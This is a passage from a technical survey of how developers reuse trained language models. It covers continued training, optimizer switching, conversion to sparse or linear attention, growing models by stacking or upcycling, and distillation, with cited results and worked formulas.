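The trick, called shrink and perturb, seems to work by lowering the network's confidence in its predictions. A warm-started network makes almost no error on the old pictures, so the new ones dominate the corrections to its weights. In a simple network, shrinking all the weights lowers this confidence without changing which category the network ranks highest for each picture. The old pictures then produce corrections of about the same size as the new ones. Stronger shrinking tended to improve accuracy but lengthen training, so the developer chooses a point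 between the old network and a random one.

There is good reason to think that language models mostly don't behave like this. If they did, continued pretraining would be a poor choice. Ash and Adams's networks trained on the same images hundreds of times, 350 in one experiment, and reached perfect training accuracy. A language model is pretrained on most of its text only once, so it has little chance to memorise a passage, and the text it trains on is nearly as unfamiliar to it as held-out text. The imbalance between thoroughly familiar and unfamiliar examples should therefore be much weaker.

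The warm start helped in the language experiments, which fits this explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues' small network, continued on SlimPajama without replay, reached a loss of 2.50 on it, while a new network trained only on SlimPajama reached 2.53. For German, the losses were 1.11 for the continued network and 1.17 for the new one.

The argument from repetition is an inference, and one of Ash and Adams's own results weakens it. Just a few passes over the first half of the pictures did some damage, well before the network had memorised them. Developers who repeat text many times because they lack enough good text would also be training under conditions closer to those of the image experiments. A cautious company could check for the problem with little compute by running both kinds of start on a small network.

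### Loss of plasticity

A warm start that helps the first time may not keep helping. After very long training, a network can become slow to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, since a network can lose plasticity while retaining everything it has learned.

Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to plasticity loss in *Nature* in 2024. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) summarises their experiments on simple image tasks, which found that plasticity loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in small networks. Dohare and colleagues' remedy was to reset nearly inactive units of the network from time to time.

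Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded it. The main model never trained on Vietnamese, so this test measured its ability to learn something new.

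At first, practice in other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at learning it. The models with 5 and 12 million weights declined from the second cycle onwards, while the one with 83 million held out until after the seventh. Resetting the optimizer before each language did not prevent the decline, which places the cause in the weights. The point of decline followed a power law:

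T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Doubling the number of weights in a model multiplies the number of tokens before the decline starts by about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion weights, the decline would start after 1.8 trillion tokens (360 blocks of 5 billion), and for one with 7 billion weights, after about 9 trillion.

These predictions go well beyond the sizes tested but agree with some outside evidence. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite experiments by Springer and colleagues (2025) in which models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent harm after 2 trillion tokens.

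Switching abruptly between languages is an unusual way to train a model and might have caused the loss of plasticity, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest suitable models, of 5, 12 and 27 million weights, on all eight languages mixed together. Plasticity still declined, so ordinary pretraining can evidently reduce it too. The decline came later for the largest of the three, which fell below its starting ability after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

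It is unclear how much this should worry a developer. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it, and the researchers had to restrict and smooth their measurements to determine when it began. All the models trained at a constant learning rate, which few commercial models use throughout training. The cause is also unknown. Weights grew larger, some units became nearly inactive, and some attention components spread their attention over everything or concentrated it on very little, but none of these changes matched the decline in every model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest shrink and perturb as one of several remedies, but they have not tried it.

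For the company with a 100-day-old model, the finding implies that a further day of training gradually comes to help an old network less than a new one, though this happens later for larger models. A related effect, the saturation of a reused model, matters more in deciding whether to start again.

### Changing the optimizer

Training an existing model on new data only requires further updates to its weights. Switching to a new optimizer is harder because it updates the weights differently from the optimizer that produced them. Muon is the obvious optimizer to test on a model trained with AdamW, since it can cut pretraining compute by up to roughly half.

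Both start from the gradient, the grid of numbers that records how the error responds to a small change in each weight. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the weight by

−(learning rate) × m / (√v + a tiny constant)

Dividing by √v evens out the steps from one weight to the next. (AdamW also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.) Muon keeps only the average of the gradient, M, and treats it as a matrix. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon discards the strengths and changes the weights by

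−(learning rate) × UVᵀ

so every direction gets a step of about the same size.

AdamW and Muon can update the same block of four weights differently. Suppose the gradient is steady, with 3 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second. AdamW divides each number by its own size, so it moves all four weights equally. Muon instead works with the gradient's two directions, one that changes both inputs together, with strength 4, and one that changes them in opposite directions, with strength 2. It gives both the same strength, which produces a step with 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second, so only two of the weights move. AdamW's equal step acts only along the stronger direction. Over a long run, differences like this leave the two optimizers with differently structured weights.

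In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) measured the effect of changing optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained two nanochat models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to similar test scores. They then fine-tuned each with both optimizers on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The results below are each model's perplexity after fine-tuning divided by its perplexity before, so 0.716 means that perplexity fell by 28.4%.

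| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Low-rank update, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Low-rank update, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights could change, each model did best with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Switching optimizers gave about 3% higher perplexity for the model pretrained with Muon and 1% higher for the one pretrained with Adam.

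The penalty was clearer in Llama 2-7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion weights that was pretrained with Adam. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It solved 61.7% of them after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. The gap was about one point for programming, and there was no gap for common-sense questions.

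Their explanation is that Adam favours solutions in which no single weight is very large, while Muon favours ones in which no single direction is very strong. They proved this for simplified versions of the two optimizers on a small linear problem, and found that real networks trained with Muon spread their strength over more directions. If an optimizer pushes a network towards a different structure, its updates can disrupt what the network has learned.

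Two other measurements support the idea. A mismatched optimizer worked best at a lower learning rate, as one would expect if its steps did more harm. Llama also learned less and forgot more with Muon than with Adam. On common-sense tests, where the mathematics training tended to lower scores, the original model averaged 63.5%, compared with 56.8% after training with Adam and 55.4% after training with Muon.

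Smaller changes should then do less damage, and Qu and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes the old weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + c × BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and c is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. At that rank, the correction can change the network in only eight directions at a time.

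With this limit, the mismatch penalty shrank by 39% for the small Muon model and by 78% for the small Adam model, and both optimizers scored 59.6% on GSM8K. When Qu and colleagues raised the rank, which lets the correction behave more like full fine-tuning, Muon's mathematics results fell behind again. This is good evidence for their explanation but not much help to a company that wants Muon's advantage, because the low-rank result was still two points below ordinary fine-tuning with Adam, and a correction with so little capacity is a doubtful way to learn from trillions of tokens.

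Fine-tuning is also a much smaller job than continued pretraining. The Llama model was trained for a single pass over at most 100,000 examples, whereas a long second round of pretraining might give the weights time to take on the structure that suits Muon. Muon's faster progress could then outweigh the early damage, particularly if the developer replayed old text. Qu and colleagues' experiments do not settle whether it would. For now, a developer can count on Muon's savings when training a new network, but should test it on a small copy of an existing network before relying on it there.

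Even for a new network, the saving may be worth less than the pretraining figures suggest. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million weights and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times in total on mathematics, instructions and music. They measured how well each pretrained model could learn the new task for a given amount of forgetting.

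Muon always gave the lower loss at the end of pretraining. After short pretraining, its models also fine-tuned better. With enough pretraining text, however, AdamW's models learned more in fine-tuning and forgot less. This reversal came earlier in larger models. On one set of mathematics questions, it came at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in models with 30 million weights and at 10 in models with 600 million. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per weight, so on these questions AdamW was already ahead for a model of the larger size trained by that rule.

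Li, Gai and colleagues trace the reversal to how safely a model's correct predictions beat the alternatives. A language model scores every possible next token. They subtract the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the right one, and divide by the spread of the wrong scores:

margin-to-spread ratio = (right score − mean wrong score) / standard deviation of wrong scores

If the right token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio is (12 − 2) / 2.5 = 4. When the ratio is low, a small disturbance such as fine-tuning can more easily lift a wrong token above the right one. Muon's models had the higher ratio after little pretraining, but AdamW's did after a lot. This is in line with the fine-tuning results, although the ratio and the fine-tuning results did not always reverse at the same point. For a much simpler memory model, Li, Gai and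 colleagues proved that a single step of plain gradient descent, standing in for AdamW, similarly improves relative to a step of Muon as the number of facts to store grows.

Their experiments qualify Qu and colleagues' findings in one respect. Models pretrained with AdamW did consistently better when fine-tuned with AdamW, but neither optimizer was consistently better for models pretrained with Muon, so matching the optimizers may matter mainly for older models. All the networks were small, and it is uncertain whether the reversal would hold for the far larger ones that several leading developers now train with Muon. If it does, a company that expects to keep modifying its next model might reasonably train it with a slower optimizer to get weights that are easier to change later.

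### Models that write their own training data

A model can also write its own text for further training, as in SEAL, the method described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Given a new passage, the model writes notes that restate it and draw conclusions from it, and a low-rank update trains the model on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that make the updated model better at answering questions about the passage without access to it. After this reinforcement learning, training on the model's notes improved its answers more than training on the passage alone. But over successive updates, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse.

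## Changing the architecture or size of a trained model

Continued training does not change a network's architecture, so developers can apply an architectural advance to an existing model only by converting or enlarging it. So far, they have mostly converted models to make them cheaper to run and enlarged them to make them more capable.

### DeepSeek's switch to sparse attention

In ordinary attention, also called full attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's alternative, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, adds a small component called the lightning indexer to each layer. The indexer gives every earlier token a quick score, and the main attention then processes only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the current token t and an earlier token s,

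score(t, s) = sum over j of w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

Here q(t, j) and k(s) are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and their product is large when the tokens match well. The indexer makes several comparisons side by side, numbered j, and w sets how much each one counts. At the end of a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, the main attention processes 64 times fewer tokens than before. The indexer still scores every token, but its comparisons need much less computation.

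DeepSeek added this mechanism to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model it had already released. The company started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of the base model, which could already handle texts of 128K tokens (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

An untrained indexer would have excluded tokens that the main attention needed, so in the first stage DeepSeek kept full attention running and froze every weight outside the indexer. For each token, the training program added up the attention that the existing layer gave to each earlier token and scaled the totals to sum to 1. It then trained the indexer to reproduce this distribution, a method related to distillation. The stage took 1,000 steps of 16 texts each, or 2.1 billion tokens, at a learning rate of 0.001.

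In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained all the weights, so that the rest of the network could adapt to using fewer tokens. The main model learned only from its errors in predicting text, while the indexer continued to learn from the main attention. This stage took 15,000 steps of 480 texts each, or 943.7 billion tokens, at a learning rate of 0.0000073. Both stages used the same mix of text as V3.1-Terminus's training on long inputs, so better data probably doesn't explain the results.

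A smaller experiment by Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, helps separate the effects of the two stages. Zhipu applied the same procedure to its GLM-4.7-Flash model and evaluated it on RULER, a set of tests that require a model to find and combine information in long texts (*GLM-5*, 2026). With only the indexer trained, the score at 128K tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4, while scores on shorter texts hardly changed. After Zhipu trained all the weights on another 150 billion tokens, the score at 128K was 0.35 points below the original.

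DeepSeek first released the converted model as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It deliberately matched the training set-up to that of the older model, and DeepSeek published the scores side by side:

| Test | Before (V3.1-Terminus) | After (V3.2-Exp) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
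| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Competition programming (Codeforces rating) | 2046 | 2121 |
| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The converted model scored higher than the original on some tests and lower on others. According to the news site The Decoder, DeepSeek attributed the lower scores mostly to shorter answers on complex reasoning tests, and said the gap disappeared when the two models used similar numbers of tokens. Outside evidence also suggests that quality did not decline. In blind comparisons, users rated the two models about equally, and the converted model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents.

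DeepSeek estimated serving costs from its actual service and found a large saving on long texts. Its public prices give a rougher idea of the saving. DeepSeek announced price cuts of more than 50% on the day of the release. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the price of a million output tokens fell 75% to $0.42. The price of a million newly processed input tokens fell from $0.56 to $0.28. The Stack also reported that the cuts applied to both models, so they can't all reflect the cost of running the new design.

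*GLM-5* puts the reduction in attention computation at roughly 1.5 to 2 times for long texts, far less than the 64-fold reduction in tokens might suggest. One reason is the indexer, which *IndexCache* (2026) identifies as a significant share of total attention computation at long lengths because its work still grows with the square of the text's length.

The conversion itself may need far fewer than a trillion tokens. Zhipu used a similar first stage for GLM-5 but only 20 billion tokens in the second, compared with 28.5 trillion to train the whole base model. On four long-text tests, the converted model matched the original on one, beat it on two, and scored 63.0 to the original's 66.3 on the fourth, which requires combining facts from different passages. Zhipu then fine-tuned both versions on the same data and found no difference in training error or test scores. These checks were narrower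 than DeepSeek's, but they suggest that such a conversion can take less than 0.1% of the tokens used in pretraining.

Both companies converted a base model, so they had to do post-training afterwards. For the final DeepSeek-V3.2, that stage cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Much of the money went toward new abilities rather than repairing old ones, but a company still can't convert its finished assistant and put it straight back into service.

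Starting from a trained network may even make sparse attention easier to introduce. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that attention patterns change rapidly at the start of training, which makes early selection unreliable. Its method therefore starts even new models with a short period of full attention, from which the indexer that makes the selection learns, and uses the same warm-up when converting existing models. A trained model has already passed through the unstable period, so its indexer can learn from settled attention patterns.

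### From full attention to linear attention

Sparse attention leaves every earlier token available in case the model needs it. Linear attention changes the network more deeply, by replacing the record of individual tokens with a summary of fixed size. In the notation of Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, the layer updates the summary S at each token and then reads from it:

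S(t) = F(t) × S(t − 1) + k(t)ᵀ × v(t)

output(t) = q(t) × S(t)

F controls how much of the old summary remains, k and v hold what the new token adds, and q determines what the layer reads out. S takes up the same memory after a hundred thousand tokens as after a hundred, so long texts take far fewer resources to process. But a summary of fixed size can't hold everything exactly. If a phone number appears once on page 3 of a long document, full attention can still retrieve it on page 200, but linear attention may have overwritten it. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, in which a few layers keep full attention.

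In *Jet-Nemotron* (2025), Gu, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA converted two small open models from the Qwen2.5 series. To decide which layers should keep full attention, they built a temporary network with both full attention and its replacement in every layer, trained it while switching randomly between the two, and then searched for the best arrangement. Two or three layers were crucial for retrieving information from a text, and two for answering multiple-choice exam questions.

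The smaller converted model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, has full attention in only two layers. Two more use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, and the rest use a new form of linear attention. Gu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the original on 50 billion tokens, with the feed-forward blocks frozen. These blocks sit between the attention layers, process each token separately and hold a large part of the weights. The researchers then trained all the weights on another 350 billion tokens, including more high-quality mathematics and code.

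With inputs of 64K tokens, the converted model produced 2,885 tokens per second on one chip, 12 times the 241 produced by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model it came from. The advertised speedup of 47 times is relative to Qwen3-1.7B, a slower model. Average scores also rose from 38.4 to 49.6 in mathematics, from 52.0 to 59.5 in programming and from 72.4 to 74.2 in retrieval, although scores on two of the three retrieval tests fell slightly.

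The conversion made the model both faster and more accurate, but the extra training probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. The second stage of that training added text chosen to improve mathematics and code, and the model also grew from 1.5 to 2.0 billion weights. A fair test of the architecture would train the unconverted Qwen model on the same 400 billion tokens, but the published comparison uses Qwen as released.

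Zhipu ran a cleaner comparison for *GLM-5*. It converted half of the attention layers in an older model with 9 billion weights in four ways, and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. Two versions used sliding windows of attention, in every other layer or in layers selected by a search. The other two used Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. These were the scores with inputs of 128K tokens:

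| Version | Finding and combining facts (RULER) | Finding code in a large project (RepoQA) | Learning from examples in the prompt (HELMET-ICL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 75.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Sliding window in every other layer | 44.9 | 39.3 | 63.5 |
| Sliding window in selected layers | 69.6 | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 | 74.8 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0 | 58.5 | 81.8 |

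Every conversion hurt exact retrieval, even when half of the layers kept full attention. Learning from examples suffered less, and the simplified linear version improved at it. Text length explains part of the losses in the table, because Zhipu trained the converted versions on texts of at most 64K tokens. When Zhipu tested them at 64K, the simplified linear version lost 3.6 points on RULER instead of 8.3.

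The simplified Gated DeltaNet did better than the standard one because it left out the parts that have no counterpart in ordinary attention, which let Zhipu fill the new layer entirely with old weights. In an already trained model, the best new component may be the one that most resembles what it replaces, even if a different design would do better in a new model.

Sparse attention can also lose information, although *GLM-5* contrasts it with these losses by calling it "lossless by construction". An indexer that selects 2,048 tokens can miss one that matters, and GLM-5's score fell on one of the four tests. But a missed token is still available when the model generates the next one, whereas a linear layer can't recover what it has overwritten. This probably explains why developers could use sparse attention in every layer.

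Converting a model to linear attention can now take much less training data. Chen and colleagues' method uses 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data of the Qwen3 models they converted. The earlier methods they list used more, from 7 billion tokens to Jet-Nemotron's 400 billion. Chen and colleagues copy the attention weights into the linear layers and train each new layer separately to match the old one's output. They then test how replacing each layer affects retrieval, and keep full attention in the quarter of layers where it matters most. Finally, they train the whole model to imitate the original, then fine-tune it on longer texts.

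They report performance comparable to that of the original models, with better results on long texts. *DASH* (2026) found that its converted models retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models did. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) replaced 75% of the full-attention layers in models with 4 and 7 billion weights and recovered their long-text retrieval and reasoning at low cost.

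Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), only one earlier linear conversion method, LoLCATs, had been applied to models with several hundred billion weights. Its developers tested long inputs only on a version with 8 billion weights, which had to find a password in an 8K-token text. It failed unless the conversion had included training on that task.

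A converted model may also perform worse than one trained from scratch with the new architecture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is typical of hybrids. A company could still use conversion to test a design cheaply, as Gu and colleagues suggest. They think a design that fails in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining.

### Widening a network without changing its output

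The conversions above leave a model at roughly the same size. To gain from scale, a developer has to add weights, which could disrupt the existing ones. *Stacking Your Transformers* (Du et al., 2024) traces the modern solution back to Net2Net, a 2015 method that enlarges a network so that it initially gives exactly the same outputs as before.

Consider a layer with two neurons, the units that each compute one number. For some input, the first neuron has the value 4 and the second has the value 1. The next layer multiplies these values by outgoing weights of 3 and 2 and adds them:

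4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14

Now add a third neuron as a copy of the first, with the same incoming weights. It will have the same value as the first neuron for every input. If the developer also halves the outgoing weight of both copies, from 3 to 1.5, the result is

4 × 1.5 + 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 14

The network is now wider but computes the same function. A developer can similarly add depth by inserting a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. This is easy in a Transformer because each layer adds its result to its input, so a new layer that produces only zeros has no effect.

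The two copied neurons have the same values and the same outgoing weights, so training would update them identically and they would remain copies. The third neuron would then add computation without any benefit. Adding a little noise, or splitting the outgoing weight unevenly, such as into 1 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 1.5, lets the copies develop differently.

When a trained network is enlarged, keeping its output unchanged preserves the benefit of its earlier training at that point. Experiments are needed to show whether this also gives the larger network a good start, and the results for language models are rather surprising.

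### Stacking layers

Du and colleagues compared four ways to fill in the new weights: copying old ones, computing them from the old ones with a learned formula, setting them to zero, and choosing them at random. They tried each for adding layers and for widening existing ones. In every case, they trained a model with 400 million weights on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion, and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. This took about as much compute as training a new model of the larger size on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how much faster or slower each version reached the same loss:

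| Source of the new weights | Adding layers | Widening layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of old weights | 49.1% faster | 0.7% slower |
| Learned formula | 48.6% faster | 15.4% slower |
| Zeros | 46.6% faster | 17.9% slower |
| Random numbers | 25.7% slower | 13.8% slower |

The best and simplest method was depth stacking, in which the developer takes a trained network of, say, 6 layers and stacks four copies of it, so that layers 1 to 6 repeat as layers 7 to 12 and so on. The stacked network does not compute the same function as the small one, because layer 7 receives the output of layer 6 but its weights were trained to process the output of the token table. It still learned much faster than a new network. Widening by copying, which does preserve the function, gave no benefit.

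Du and colleagues tested whether preserving the function might be harmful. They added 20% random noise to the widened network, and after 40 billion tokens it did slightly better than the exact copy. Stacked networks also did slightly better with 20% noise, but clearly worse with more. Stacking layers with random weights was no better than ordinary training from scratch, so the old weights evidently help. But it seems they can help without reproducing the old model's behaviour exactly.

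The advantage held up in larger models. A stacked model with 7 billion weights took 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a new model reached after 300 billion. Du and colleagues describe this as a 54.6% speed-up, which means about 35% less training compute. For a model with 3 billion weights, the speed-up was 54.5% at 240 billion tokens.

How long the advantage lasts is less certain. In a 750-billion-token run on a model with 410 million weights, the speed-up fell from 53.1% at 400 billion tokens to 31.0% at 700 billion. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the gap in loss and predict that some benefit would remain beyond 8 trillion tokens, but that is more than ten times as many tokens as they trained on, and a fresh model could eventually overtake a grown one. They also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling whenever more urgent jobs needed the chips, so the comparison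 doesn't show how the finished models would have differed.

To decide when to grow, they trained small models for between 0 and 50 billion tokens before stacking them. Even 1 billion tokens helped considerably, but for any given total budget there was a best amount, beyond which more training of the small model made the large one worse. They summarise it as

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

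where d is the number of tokens for the small model, N the number of weights in the large one, and C the total compute in FLOP. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly what 300 billion tokens require, the formula gives about 20 billion tokens. As for how much to grow, the best factor was between 2 and 4, and they recommend 4. Growing in one step worked better than doubling twice with training in between.

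This advice limits what stacking can do for an existing model. Du and colleagues deliberately grew their small models early, after little training, and results got worse when they waited longer. A company's current model may have trained on trillions of tokens, far beyond the range of these experiments. The experiments support growth as a way to save compute when starting a new model, but they don't show that a company could save compute by stacking four copies of its finished model to make a successor.

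The Chinese technology company Meituan used growth this way to train a large commercial model. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights, about 27 billion of which process each token. Meituan first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies to make 28 layers, and continued training on the same learning-rate schedule. The full run used more than 20 trillion tokens, so the 14-layer version trained on less than 1% of the text.

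In Meituan's experiments, the error of a stacked model rose at first, then fell quickly and ended below that of a model started from random weights. The published example uses 6 billion weights per token, so it doesn't directly measure how much growing LongCat-Flash from a smaller model saved. The report also warns that training the small model for too long may reduce how much the large one learns from each token, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding.

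LongCat-Flash shows that at least one developer of large, competitive models used growth in 2025. It is harder to say how common the practice is, because the leading American companies publish little about how they set the starting weights of their models.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Developers can also grow a dense model, which uses all its weights for each token, into a mixture of experts, a process called upcycling. They copy each feed-forward block several times to create the experts, add a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them, and continue training.

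As with the copied neuron, the enlarged model at first gives the same outputs as the old one. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) explains that all the experts start out identical, so it doesn't matter which ones the router chooses. The copies can then become different because each expert receives different tokens and so gets different corrections.

A fair test of upcycling compares the upcycled model with the original dense model trained further, as *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) did. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) trained a dense model with 2 billion weights on another 100 billion tokens, and did the same with an upcycled version. The dense model soon stopped improving much, while the upcycled one continued to improve and finished with a loss 1.1% lower. This gain is modest, and training on the same number of tokens does not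 necessarily take the same compute. If the router sends each token to two experts, the upcycled model uses more compute per token than the dense one.

Upcycling also beat training a mixture of experts from scratch when the remaining budget was much smaller than the original pretraining budget. The 2024 study leaves open whether upcycling would still be worthwhile with a larger remaining budget.

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* finds that the extra experts add less when the old model is better. A dense model that has trained for longer gives the upcycled model a lower initial loss, but the copied weights are already close to the best ones for a single block working alone, so the experts have more difficulty specialising. This is another form of the saturation of a reused model, and it is the most serious problem for a company that wants to enlarge its existing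 model, which will normally have had as much training as the company could afford.

### What stays fixed

All of these operations leave some early decisions unchanged, such as the choice of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The first and last tables of weights in a language model have an entry for each token, so a new tokenizer would need new tables, but the rest of the network was trained with the old ones. For example, Meituan made LongCat-Flash's tokenizer treat each digit separately to improve the model's mathematics. A company whose old model uses one token for several digits would not get that improvement from sparse attention, stacking or upcycling.

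The original training text also continues to affect a converted model. A developer can add better text during the training that follows a conversion, as Gu and colleagues did, and this may make up for many of the original text's weaknesses. But the developer can't redo the early part of pretraining with a different balance of languages or stricter filtering.

The old model's structure also limits the new one. DeepSeek fitted its sparse attention to the particular form of attention in V3.1-Terminus because it wanted to continue from that model. Zhipu had more freedom with GLM-5. It increased the total number of weights from GLM-4.5's 355 billion to 744 billion while using fewer layers, and it gave the model fewer but larger attention heads so that it would run better on chips other than the ones DeepSeek had chosen its design for. Stacking can only add layers, and widening did not help in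 Du and colleagues' tests. Modifying a trained model therefore mostly cannot fix a network that is too narrow or poorly suited to the company's chips.

When one of these operations goes wrong, ordinary tests may not reveal it. Before any further training, Zhipu replaced every other full-attention layer in its 9-billion-weight model with sliding-window attention over 4,096 tokens. On RULER tests with 128K-token inputs, the modified model scored 6.5, compared with the original's 75.3, and at 8K it scored 54.0, compared with 93.7. At 4K it scored 94.9, almost the same as the original's 95.2, so a developer who tested only short inputs would have missed the problem.

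To check whether growing a model helped, the developer needs to compare it with a second model trained from scratch with the same total compute. A stacked model's error normally jumps at first, so an early rise doesn't mean that growth has failed. A later fall doesn't prove that it worked either, because a new model's error would also have fallen. Du and colleagues mention FLM-101B, an earlier language model built by growth, whose developers had no such baseline, so its results don't show how much the method helped.

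Mistakes can also occur after training. In November 2025, DeepSeek found that its demonstration code for running V3.2-Exp put the numbers that encode word positions in the wrong order for the indexer, though not for the main attention. The error didn't affect the weights, but anyone who used the code might have got worse answers and blamed the conversion.

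## Passing a trained model's abilities to a successor by distillation

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns only from the outputs of the old one (the teacher) and takes none of its weights. The developer can therefore change early choices they may now regret, such as the tokenizer, and train the student with a newer optimizer. Converting or enlarging the old network keeps many of its weights, and those early choices with them.

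Distillation does not change the teacher's weights, so it does not improve the existing model. It can make a successor cheaper to train, or transfer a large model's gains to a smaller model that costs less to run.

### What the student learns from

At each position in the text, distillation trains the successor to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, whereas ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict the single token that came next.

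Suppose a text reads "She parked the car", the networks have seen the first three words, and only three words could come next. Two students give "car" the same probability but differ on the other words:

| | car | van | piano | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Student A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Student B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

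The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "car", so it is the same for both students. The distillation loss counts every word:

distillation loss = −(sum over all words a of p(a) × log q(a))

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. For student A, the loss is −(0.6 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.4 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.92, using natural logarithms. Student B has a higher loss because it gives a piano a higher probability than a van.

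The two methods also adjust the weights differently. Ordinary training would lower student B's score for "van" because it was not the next word in this text, while distillation would raise it. Without a teacher, a student would need many sentences about parking to learn that "van" is a plausible next word.

Developers can combine the two losses:

student's loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × τ² × distillation loss

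The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. For the distillation loss, the training program divides both networks' scores by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities flatter. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives the unlikely words more influence. Flattening also shrinks the corrections, and the factor τ² compensates for that.

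*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) used a high temperature and recommended keeping a small term in the loss for the correct answer. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students, and that students trained only on the teacher's probabilities did about as well as those trained on the best mixture of those probabilities and the correct answers.

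A developer can also have the teacher write text and train the student on it in the ordinary way. This helps when the developer can see only the teacher's answers, or when the two models have different tokenizers and their probabilities do not correspond. Each sample contains less information than the teacher's full probabilities, but a teacher that gives "car" a probability of 0.6 will write it about 60% of the time. With enough samples, the student is therefore trained toward the same probabilities, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) treats the two objectives as equivalent.

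Both methods can train the student only on text that it did not write. When the student later works alone, an early mistake can take it into situations that never came up in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher score each token. In the words of *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student "determines where supervision is evaluated", while the teacher supplies the target probabilities there. The usual version penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but a good line of reasoning has no effect on training if the student never produces it.

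Developers can use the methods in sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes first training small models on answers written by teacher models, to give them basic reasoning ability, and then training them to match the teacher's probabilities on answers they generate themselves.

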